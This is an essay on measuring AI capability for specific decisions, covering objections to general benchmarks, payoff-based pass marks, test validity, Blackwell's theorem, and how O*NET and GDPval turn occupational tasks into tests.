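# Measuring AI Capability Only Where a Decision Needs It: Bounded Task Domains and the Case for a General Measure

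## The argument against general measurement, and the reply that none is needed

Capability measurement is the part of AI research that tries to find out what AI systems can do. Capability here means what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it for the task, which may differ from what it tends to do in ordinary use. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark might hold a thousand mathematics problems with known answers, and the score would be the share that a system gets right. People read such a score either narrowly, as a description of performance on problems like the ones in the set, or broadly, as evidence of how capable the system is across many kinds of tasks, including untested ones. A general capability quantity is a single number meant to support the broad reading.

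Benchmarks existed before people treated them as measures of general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in the 1960s buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar arrangement, with shared data, competing teams and a referee who kept score. In both settings, the test stood in for a job that somebody wanted done. Later came ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks. Their makers and users treated success on them as progress towards vision or language understanding in general.

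### The finite-test-set argument

The case against the broad reading comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The tasks that a general system may face are unlimited, and nobody has a list of them.
2. Every test set is finite.
3. To project a score from tested tasks to untested ones, an evaluator needs a sampling frame: a list, or a rule that does the work of a list, from which to draw the test tasks.
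4. Nobody has a sampling frame for all tasks.
5. So no test set measures general capability.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, has a blunter version: "general intelligence is general. Benchmarks are specific."

Premise 2 does very little to support the argument, because finite samples routinely support claims about enormous populations. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from some population and scores each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the sample average misses the population average by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), whether the population has ten thousand members or infinitely many. With 1,000 tasks, the sample average falls within about 4.3 percentage points of the population average at least 95% of the time.

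But the result holds only if the sample is drawn at random, which requires a population to draw from. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as approximating the impossible job of testing every input by using "a sufficiently representative set of examples". Choosing such a set requires knowing what the examples should represent. According to Raji and colleagues, the makers of GLUE gathered some thirty proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats, and ended up with eight or nine tasks. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an English word database built for other purposes. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". A GLUE score therefore cannot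 be given a margin of error as an estimate of language understanding, because the tasks were not drawn at random from the range of things people do with language.

Making the test set bigger does not necessarily help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on legal questions that come with the relevant texts attached fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions when somebody supplies the texts". Another ten thousand questions of the same kind would not distinguish between these descriptions, but a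 request for which the system has to find the current law could.

This is a special case of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to test, or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the concept. A careful benchmark maker could fix these faults, but Premise 4 would still hold however well the benchmark was made.

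The argument is weak at premise 3, because there are ways other than sampling to draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. A doctor who puts a thermometer under a patient's tongue relies on a known connection between the mouth and the rest of the body, not on a sample of the patient's tissues. If scores on very different tasks are correlated across systems, a modest test might predict performance on tasks that nobody listed. Whether they are correlated is an empirical question that no argument about lists can settle. Roitblat would object that a correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it, so a system might pass by some trick that works only on that test. He is right as a point of logic, but the objection shows only that the inference is uncertain, as most inferences from effects to causes are, and not that it is worthless.

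### The reply, in three strengths

One can accept the whole argument and still hold that no general measure is needed. An employer thinking of giving invoices to an AI system wants to know how well it handles invoices. A regulator worried about attacks on power grids wants to know whether the system helps with those. Neither needs the missing list of all tasks. They need a decision-relevant measure, one whose result could change a named choice by a named party. Such a measure covers only a bounded task domain, which is a stated set of tasks with limits and weights. A sampling frame may well exist for a bounded domain. One candidate is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their occupations.

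The reply that no general measure is needed can mean three different things. The practical version is that decisions need specific measures. The sceptical version is that there is no general quantity to measure. The eliminative version is that researchers and companies should stop producing general scores. People tend to conflate these versions in discussion, but they need quite different support.

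To defend the practical version, it is enough to show, for each real decision, that a domain test would settle what testing can settle. Reynolds gives an invented example in which an employment-law group in Ontario is considering a drafting tool built on a model with a high legal-reasoning score. The firm wants the tool for only two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how long a period of reasonable notice is likely to be. It takes 200 requests of each kind from its closed files, has lawyers list the controlling authorities before they see any output, and counts the memos that still contain a substantive defect after a lawyer's review. It tolerates a defect rate of up to 3%. In the invented results, the termination-clause memos pass, with one defect in 200 and an upper confidence bound of 2.35%. The notice memos fail, with 18 defects and two citations that can't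 be traced. The firm still has to weigh costs and professional duties, but it never needed an opinion on whether the model reasons well about law in general. Reynolds calls this "replacement", meaning that local evidence takes the place of the long inference from the benchmark, while the broad question stays open.

There is also evidence that claims made without a local test can be wrong. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools retrieved answers from trusted databases, but a preregistered evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. *BenchBrowser* (2026) calls it a "perilous assumption" that public benchmarks are reliable proxies for specific uses. It presents a tool that searches more than twenty benchmarks for items matching a given use. For "writing programming functions", the items it found were heavily weighted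 towards Python, and model rankings changed from one subset to another. Even an accurate score can be high enough for one use and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but somebody sorting mushrooms for dinner would want 99% or more.

None of this bears on the sceptical version. A lorry driver approaching a low bridge needs to know the lorry's height and not its weight, but the lorry still has a weight, and the next bridge may have a weight limit. To show that general capability does not exist, a sceptic would need facts about how performance on different tasks is related, or a proof that the notion is incoherent. The finite-test-set argument provides neither by itself, since a thing can exist even if a given method can't measure it. The argument comes close to showing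 incoherence if general capability means average performance over all tasks. That average needs weights, and no weighting of all possible tasks is the natural one. Without weights, the average is undefined rather than merely unknown. This is a fair objection to averages, but it doesn't apply to a common cause that makes systems better or worse at many things at once.

The eliminative version is a recommendation about conduct, so it should be judged by weighing the harm general numbers do against their usefulness. Raji and colleagues offer examples of the harm. Microsoft announced in January 2021 that one of its models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this a milestone "toward general AI"; Baidu cheated on ImageNet to inflate claims about its products. An eliminativist would also have to show that the people who now use general numbers could do their work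 without them. The recommendation is only loosely linked to scepticism. Someone who believes general capability is real might still want companies to stop advertising it, while someone who thinks it is a fiction might keep the index as a handy summary, much as a statistical office publishes a price index without supposing that "the price level" is an object in the world.

### Who holds which version

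Raji and colleagues take their title from a 1974 Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. They write that the remedy for such a museum "is not to add more rooms". They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context, which is the practical version of the argument against general measurement. For broader questions they propose other methods, including audits, adversarial tests, error analysis, and ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. So they would eliminate only the dataset presented as a general measure, and they don't object to broad inquiry. ImageNet and GLUE are old examples now, but better scores don't answer the complaint, because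 it concerns how people chose the tasks.

A current example of "other methods" is the approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which favours small numbers of messy real-world tasks, with people available to clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The paper argues that benchmarks can either overstate or understate capability. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train for. They may understate it when they have hundreds of tasks, because getting a system's best performance on each is expensive.

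Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of 4 August on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no current scale of AI capability has units of equal size. He advises "where possible, deflate to specifics". Instead of asking how capable AI has become, one might ask whether it is a major cybersecurity risk, and look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly catalogued software vulnerabilities and cyber evaluations. Lewis considers full scepticism but does not adopt it. If someone defined a childhood's happiness as proportional to the dollar value of the birthday presents, we would know the definition was bad, and we could not know that if "happy childhood" meant nothing beyond its measures. He grants that benchmarks put models in roughly the right order. For the public's questions about AI in general, he suggests economic indicators as perhaps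 the least bad summary.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leans further towards doing without a general measure. It proposes tracking milestones directly "instead of collapsing them into a number", and showing how much better models have become by putting sample outputs side by side. The post is sceptical but "pretty unsure" about whether pooling an enormous number of tasks would cancel out the distortions. Roitblat comes nearest to the sceptical version of the argument, since he suspects that general intelligence "may not be susceptible to such a scale". But he doesn't object to a benchmark whose task is itself the goal, such as reading radiographs correctly.

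### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, share much of this suspicion and draw a different moral. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that we want systems which do many things (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can stand for the rest (stability), and that a real inner trait called intelligence explains the results (realism). They discard stability and realism. Part of their evidence is that models which do well on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, do not reliably do well on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That is modest evidence, since popularity with voters is a doubtful yardstick too. But they don't need much from it, because they propose to keep generality and define it with no reference to intelligence. Let Q be a probability distribution over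 tasks and f(M, t) the performance of model M on task t, scaled from 0 to 1. Then

G(M) = E[f(M, t)], with t drawn from Q,

that is, expected performance on a task drawn from Q. They also show, by way of Hoeffding's inequality, that averaging over n independent tasks shrinks the estimation error by a factor of roughly √n.

The difficulty is Q. Dhar and colleagues ask only for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" at the time of testing, but premise 4 denies that such a sample exists. If an employer supplies Q, such as the mix of work in one department, then G(M) is well defined and measures a bounded domain, perhaps a wide one. Without a Q, G(M) is undefined and the √n result does not apply.

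Their second definition is meant to capture reliability. Two systems can have the same average success while one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They plot success against task difficulty, compute the spread S of success along that axis, and take 1/S as the degree of generality. This captures a difference that the average misses, but it can't measure how capable a system is. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond scores about 0.11. The calculation also needs a difficulty scale, and again needs Q to determine which tasks to average at each level.

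Their answer to the objection "we don't need generality" is most relevant to the reply. They argue that narrow systems are brittle and hard to maintain, and that where tasks drift, a system must be general to be robust. This is an argument about which systems to build, but Dhar and colleagues treat it as an argument about what to measure. A buyer might well prefer a general system and still test it only on the buyer's own work. Drift is still a problem for anyone who measures inside a boundary, though, because the boundary covers only the tasks of the time when someone drew it. Reynolds's law firm, for example, has no evidence about next year's version of its tool, or about a third kind of request.

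The practical reply raises two questions. The first is whether an employer or a safety team can state a domain, draw tasks from it and set a pass mark well enough that the result should influence the decision. The second is who would be worse off without the general number, and how, if forecasters and governments have been relying on it for choices that no single domain covers.

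## How a decision determines what has to be measured

An evaluator measuring AI capability for a decision starts with the decision and works backwards to the test. What someone stands to gain or lose determines how good the system has to be, and the work it would do determines which tasks belong in the test. The number of tasks also depends on the decision.

### From the payoffs to a pass mark

A firm receives thousands of documents a month, and its staff write a short summary of each. It could hand this job to an AI system, with nobody checking the summaries before people rely on them. A correct summary gains the firm 8 dollars in staff time. A wrong one costs 72 dollars on average, once someone has found the mistake and repaired whatever followed from it. If p is the share of summaries that the system gets right, the expected gain per document is

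V(p) = 8p − 72(1 − p) = 80p − 72,

which is zero at p = 0.9. Deployment pays above 90% success and loses money below it. More generally, if a success gains G and a failure costs L, the choice flips at p\* = L/(G + L). *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the same rule to any yes-or-no decision in which the two possible mistakes have different costs. Here the mistakes are deploying when the summary will be wrong (72 dollars) and holding back when it would have been right (8 dollars forgone).

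Nobody can say how accurate an AI system must be until someone specifies the consequences of its errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how much the required accuracy can vary, using teams of AI agents in which one component infers things about the other agents. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that component broke even at an accuracy of 0.621 when the team had five lives and 0.845 when it had one. The break-even accuracy also depended on the kind of error. In a task-assignment setting, confusing workers of the same type never triggered the harm, and the break-even accuracy for those errors stayed at 0.261 however large the harm was. For errors that confused workers of different types, it rose from 0.693 to 0.819 as the harm grew.

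These are games and simulations, but the lesson also applies to the firm. Its figure of 72 dollars is an average over trivial and serious mistakes. A new version of the system might make fewer but worse mistakes, and then the 90% pass mark would be out of date. A careful reviewer would count the wrong summaries and record what each would have cost.

### From the work to a sample

The pass mark applies to the firm's actual work, so the firm has to state what that work is. Suppose it sorts its documents into types, where type d makes up a share w_d of the total and the system succeeds on a share p_d of that type. Then

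p = Σ w_d p_d, with Σ w_d = 1.

Weighting by number of documents works here because every document has the same payoffs. If mistakes in leases cost ten times as much as mistakes in newsletters, the firm would have to add up the payoffs for each type separately, and no single pass mark for p would be enough.

The firm also has to specify which configuration of the system it is testing, because a result for one configuration is weak evidence about another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the system's version, settings, available tools and computing budget among the things an evaluation should specify.

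The firm now draws 400 documents at random from the past three months, and experienced staff mark the system's summaries. They find 376 correct, or 94%. The usual 95% interval is

0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400),

or about 91.7% to 96.3%. All of it lies above 90%, so the firm deploys. It expects to gain 3.20 dollars a document, and about 1.34 dollars if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval. The Wilson interval, which behaves better for success rates near 100%, runs from 91.2% to 95.9% and leads to the same choice. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 6.8 points and leave the matter open, because it has to cover every possible spread of scores.

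The sample size needed depends on how far the system's accuracy is from the pass mark. At 94%, a sample of 250 would have been enough. If the staff had found 91% correct, they would have needed about 3,500 documents to rule out 90%. Checking that many might not be worthwhile, since deploying a system whose true rate is 89% loses only 80 cents a document. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) makes the general point that better measurement matters economically only if it changes a deployment valuable enough to justify the expense. The benefit doesn't have to be a saving. In the paper's worked case, the operator's spending rose from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests as the information improved.

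The choice of tasks matters as well as the number. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), a reanalysis of public agent benchmarks, warns that an evaluator who runs only some of the tasks may save money but observe the wrong groups of tasks. A document type that makes up 2% of the firm's work would contribute about eight documents to a random sample of 400, which is too few to learn much about it. If that type matters, the firm should sample it more heavily, then weight its results at 2% when calculating the total.

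### When the mix changes

Six months later, the firm takes on a client who sends handwritten inspection reports. The system summarises 70% of these correctly, and they soon make up a fifth of the work. Its overall success rate becomes

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.892,

and the firm now loses 64 cents on the average document. The choice has flipped, although the system is exactly as good as before at everything in the original test. It flipped when inspection reports passed one sixth of the total. A sample of 40,000 documents from the old mix would have given no warning, because none of them would have been an inspection report. Bounding a measurement works only while the domain and its weights hold, so whoever states a domain should also state what would trigger a new test.

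A manager who knew only the average of 89.2% would also miss the firm's best option and switch the system off. The system loses 16 dollars on each inspection report but still gains 3.20 dollars on each of the other documents. If the mail room can reliably separate the two, the firm can keep the system for the old types and gain 2.56 dollars per incoming document.

Language testers face the same problem with human candidates. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) considers English tests whose scores institutions use to predict success in academic programmes. A writing task that forbids AI gives clear evidence of a student's unaided proficiency. But if the programme expects students to write with AI, they will also have to refine prompts and verify output, which the unaided task may not test. An accurate score for unaided writing can therefore be poor evidence of how well the student will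 do in the programme.

### Validity belongs to a use

Researchers in educational testing have a settled way of describing what went wrong at the firm. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. He writes that whether a meaning established in one setting holds in another is "a persistent and perennial empirical question". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this into a procedure for writing out the argument that leads from the test responses to the proposed use and checking every assumption in it. The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, take the same position. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course doesn't justify using it to judge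 their teachers.

The firm would argue, roughly, that it should deploy because the staff marked the summaries correctly, the 400 documents represent the last three months, the coming months will resemble those months, and a wrong summary costs 72 dollars. Once the inspection reports arrived, the assumption about the coming months no longer held, though the others still did.

Messick names two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it is meant to cover, as the firm's test came to do, or it can let something irrelevant affect the scores. For example, if the staff had tested the system on clean digital files while the real post arrived as crooked scans, the score would have been too high for a reason unrelated to summarising.

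Some testing theorists dislike Messick's broad use of the word "validity". *Defining and distinguishing validity* argues that it combines two incompatible concerns, namely whether a score means what people say it means and whether they are justified in using it. The complaint is fair, since "94% on the old mix" remained true after deployment had become a bad idea. But whatever the two are called, someone still has to establish both before acting on the score.

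AI researchers have been borrowing this approach for several years. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied Messick's theory to metrics for grading machine-written text. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows Kane and first specifies the intended inference, including a decision rule that turns scores into actions. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask what evidence would show that a strong mathematics score reflects broad reasoning ability and not just skill at mathematics tests. This approach can lead to more modest claims. For example, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as observed performance and makes no claim about underlying competence.

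Measures can be easier to check in a bounded domain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework but had to drop criterion validity, which is agreement with an established standard, because no such standard exists for what it was assessing. The document firm can check a measure against its own staff's reading of the summaries.

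### Finding out what the decision is

The example assumed that the 8 dollar and 72 dollar figures were already known. Few organisations have such figures, and many haven't decided what they want to find out. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) want to move from benchmarks to what they call "decision-grade evaluation". They propose a step before choosing any test, called context specification, which turns people's scattered concerns about a deployment into named things that someone could observe.

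The team first gathers what matters to the people involved from policies, logs and interviews. It includes interviews because informal workarounds and time pressure rarely appear in documents. It then groups these concerns into defined constructs and sketches how the system's behaviour might lead to the outcomes people care about, and what evidence would show this. The team records the people involved, the workflow, the decision points, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed in a Context Brief.

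Their example is an invented rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants a tool to rank applicants for a safety-critical job, with a chatbot for asking about candidates. The people consulted in the example ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff are losing skills by relying on it, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. In the brief, recruiters are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default, so it includes questions about how often they override the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before or after the application.

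Most of this isn't about the tool's capability. An accuracy score on old applications doesn't measure whether a hurried recruiter looks past the third name. Holmes and colleagues therefore separate the questions that testers can answer on a computer from those that require watching people at work. The document firm should do the same, because the harm from a wrong summary depends partly on how soon somebody notices it, and people may read less carefully as they come to trust the system.

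Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical case can't replace a trial, that many organisations lack the skills for such an exercise, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. They deliberately don't set final metrics. The sample brief for the rail operator contains no weights and no pass mark, so someone would still have to work these out. I think the method is a sensible way to find the domain, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

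### Blackwell's theorem

The firm could do more with two scores, 94% and 70%, than with their average. The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that gives the general reason. In his sense, an experiment is anything that produces a signal about an unknown state of the world. Testing an AI system qualifies, with the quality of the system as the state and the test result as the signal. Write μ for a table with one row per state and one column per signal, in which each entry is the probability of that signal in that state. Another experiment, ν, is a garbling of μ if

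ν = μQ

for some table Q of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to 1. In other words, someone who has seen only μ's signal can produce ν's signal by relabelling, merging or adding noise, without looking at the world again.

Blackwell's theorem is that ν = μQ for some Q if and only if μ is at least as valuable as ν in every decision problem, whatever the set of actions, the payoff function and the prior belief about the state. The forward direction is easy, because a person who has μ can do the garbling herself and then act as someone with ν would. The converse is hard, and Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removed that restriction.

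QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example of garbling. One test has three possible results, which we can call high, middling and low. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Replacing every middling result with a coin toss between high and low produces a two-result test, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. The two states could represent "fit for the job" and "unfit", equally likely before the test.

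- If deploying an unfit system costs as much as deploying a fit one gains, the tests are equally useful. Either one leads to the right choice 75% of the time.
- If deploying an unfit system costs four times as much, the buyer needs to be 80% confident. A high result on the three-result test makes her 86% confident, so she sometimes deploys. On the coarser test it makes her only 75% confident, so she never deploys and the test is worthless to her.

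A score that is sufficient for one decision may therefore be useless for the next, even when both decisions concern the same system.

Computing an index from a profile of domain scores is also a garbling, though a non-random one. So, leaving aside the effort of reading it, the full profile is never worse for any decision than an index computed from it. This is a good argument against publishing only the average, but not an argument for domain tests over general ones. If a general index is built from other tests, neither it nor the firm's set of document scores is a garbling of the other. In such cases there is, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) puts it, "no context-free ranking", and different decisions may favour different measures. A profile also contains no direct evidence about untested domains. The firm's original scores are evidence about inspection reports only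 to the extent that success on one kind of document correlates with success on another, which can't be determined from the theorem.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives a related condition for a single decision. Let E(s) be the test evidence about a candidate s, and D(s) the right action. The evidence determines the action exactly when D = φ∘E for some rule φ, which means that candidates with the same evidence always have the same right action. If two candidates have the same evidence but different right actions, no statistic computed from that evidence can distinguish them.

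Mansouri and Arai looked for such failures in public scientific data. In Tox21, a chemical toxicity dataset, they grouped compounds by their results on seven laboratory tests and found that in 97.9% of the groups, those results didn't settle the outcome of an eighth. But one odd compound is enough to make a group count as mixed, and following the majority in each group produced false decisions on only 1.19% of compounds. False decisions were much more common in JARVIS, a materials dataset, where predictions of one property, formation energy, led to false decisions about another, the band gap, for 20.3% of candidates. Deciding only the clear cases and measuring the band gap for the rest reduced this to 0.128%. Only 2.46% of cases were clear, so most of the improvement came from measuring the property that the decision depended on. By their calculation, that was worth doing whenever one measurement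 cost less than about a fifth as much as a false decision.

### Domains that are themselves open-ended

Document summaries are an easy case, but legal practice is harder because nobody has a list of all the legal problems a client might bring. A critic can therefore apply the finite-test-set argument to a "bounded" domain too, and object that the domain is smaller but still unlimited.

The problem arises even within a single question. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, divide writing a test item into two stages, choosing a question and then choosing one of the many ways people might naturally phrase it. Benchmark makers control the first stage, but they don't observe how often people use each phrasing, and in practice they write one version of each question. Since language models are sensitive to wording, the score depends on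 both the model's ability and the phrasing that happened to be chosen.

I think the objection fails for work that has already happened, because an evaluator can sample that work at random without listing everything it might have contained. Reynolds's employment-law group drew its test requests from closed files. If it had drawn them at random and kept the original wording, it would have sampled the clients' phrasings along with their questions, which someone inventing requests for a benchmark cannot do. Future work that differs from past work remains a difficulty.

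A domain need only be closed enough for the stakes, and one can calculate how closed that is. Suppose that a share ε of future work falls outside the tested domain, and assume the worst, that the system fails at all of it. Overall success is then (1 − ε)p, and deployment still pays if

(1 − ε)p ≥ p\*.

With 94% success and a pass mark of 90%, the document firm can tolerate about 4.3% of its work being untested, or 1.8% if it takes the cautious approach and uses the bottom of its interval. If a wrong summary cost only 8 dollars, the pass mark would be 50%, and about 45% of the work could be untested even using the bottom of the interval. With a pass mark of 99%, only 1% of the work could be untested, even if the system were perfect on everything tested.

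This calculation assumes that failures outside the domain cost no more than failures inside it. Suppose instead that one document in 10,000 is of a kind the system always gets wrong, and that each such error costs 50,000 dollars. These errors would cost an average of 5 dollars per document, more than the expected gain of 3.20 dollars, and a random sample of 400 would have a 96% chance of containing no such document. The reply is therefore convincing only where losses are capped. Testing additional ordinary documents would hardly help. The firm would do better to have a person check anything unusual, which lowers the cost of failure, or to search deliberately for documents that could cause ruinous losses.

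Unlike a benchmark maker, someone deploying a system can also enforce the boundary. Reynolds's group can tell its lawyers to use the drafting tool only for the two tested kinds of request. Whether the lawyers will comply is an empirical question of the kind that Holmes and colleagues would answer by sending someone to the office.

But a company that wants to give every employee a general assistant for any kind of work has no boundary to enforce, and probably no usable record of its past tasks. It can split the decision into smaller ones by department, or start from a list of work that someone else has compiled, as OpenAI did when it used occupational data to build its benchmark GDPval.

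## Turning an occupational task inventory into a test

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's task inventory, is the best-known starting list for a company with no usable record of its own tasks. Its compilers have already asked what accountants, nurses and sales managers do at work, and they didn't choose the tasks to make AI systems look good or bad. But O\*NET only describes work, and an evaluator can't give an AI system a description and grade the result.

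### What O\*NET contains

O\*NET gives each occupation a set of short task statements. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,016 occupations in 23 job families, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,796 task statements. One task listed for accountants is to prepare adjusting journal entries. "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" is listed for both information security engineers and penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission.

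A second list contains 41 generalised work activities that apply across occupations, such as getting information or resolving conflicts. These divide into intermediate activities, which divide into detailed ones. An accountant and a penetration tester share few task statements, but both spend time getting information.

Most task statements also have three survey ratings: relevance to the occupation (up to 100), importance (up to 5) and frequency (up to 7). The department keeps issuing new releases of the database. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took most of its ratings from release 28.3, and Hua and colleagues used 30.2 a year later. The release number doesn't show when a given occupation was surveyed, so a rating may describe a job as it was before the people doing it had AI tools.

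Patwardhan and colleagues turned these ratings into weights. They divided frequency F, importance I and relevance R by their maximums and took the average,

a = (F/7 + I/5 + R/100) / 3,

then divided each task's a by the total for the occupation. The results are not like the weights in the example of the document firm, which were shares of its actual documents. Take two tasks that both have an importance of 4 and a relevance of 90. If people do one of them hourly (F = 7) and the other once a year at most (F = 1), a comes to 0.90 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The hourly task gets about one and a half times the weight of the yearly one, although people do it more than a thousand times as often. The ratings also leave out how long a task takes. An employer can borrow O\*NET's list, but would have to get the weights from its own records.

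### From a task statement to a test item

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the accountants' task. A firm uses electricity in December but gets the bill in January, so an adjusting entry records the cost in December's accounts. The evaluator has to supply a firm, its December ledger and the bills that arrived later, name the accounting rules that apply, and decide which software the system may use. She also has to decide whether to provide a folder with only the relevant bills or one that also contains three years of unrelated paperwork. The second version is harder, but the same O\*NET statement describes both.

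Then she needs a standard of quality. Suppose the bill is for 1,200 dollars and covers 15 December to 14 January. Seventeen of those 31 days fall in December, so about 658 dollars belong to that month. An automatic check that debits equal credits would pass an entry for the full 1,200. A check against 658 would catch that mistake but would pass an entry with no note of where the number came from. An accountant who had to sign the accounts might reject both entries. The O\*NET statement does not specify any of these choices, so two careful test writers could use it to write tests of very different difficulty.

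Hua and colleagues traced a real item through the same steps. In it, the model acts as a federal grant manager who must write a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. The public materials include no reference documents, and the prompt only names the federal rules, which the model has to find. A 54-point scoring guide covers presentation and citations. The prompt required the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the guide doesn't check this. The guide also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the prompt made an exception for conflicts of interest.

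### GDPval

That item comes from GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, looked in each for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total pay, and ended up with 44. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, involved no physical work, as classified by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The full list, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses and shipping clerks. Because the rule is based on task statements rather than hours, an occupation with many written duties can qualify even if its members spend most of the day on their feet.

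Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the main results come from these 220. They touch 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET task statements that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. The tasks exclude manual work and anything that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

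The professionals labelled their tasks with O\*NET statements, but nobody drew the tasks at random from O\*NET or from a record of work, so a GDPval score has no valid margin of error as an estimate for an occupation. Even random samples of this size would give imprecise estimates. If a model matched the professional on four of an occupation's five public tasks, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 38% to 96%. At the same success rate on the full set of 30 tasks, it would run from 63% to 90%.

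For each comparison, an expert from the occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same output agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would give 56%, so a single verdict is a noisy measurement. Patwardhan and colleagues reduced the noise by collecting nine verdicts per task for each model.

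In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, with experts rating its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score was 74% by February 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots only wins by default, so those charts aren't directly comparable with scores that include ties.

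People naturally look for the moment when a score passes 50%, but an employer may have no reason to care about it. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who gives each task to the model once, reviews the output, and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. With H for the time she needs to do the task, R for the time to review, M for the model's own time and w for its win rate, she spends on average

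M + R + (1 − w)H.

On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R 109 minutes, while M is under five minutes for GPT-5. The model saves time when w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down, while GPT-5, at 39%, made her 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of roughly 100 times, with the caveat that it ignored human oversight.

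This calculation leaves out the damage from bad work that gets through. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis, and for a hospital those failures could matter more than all the rest.

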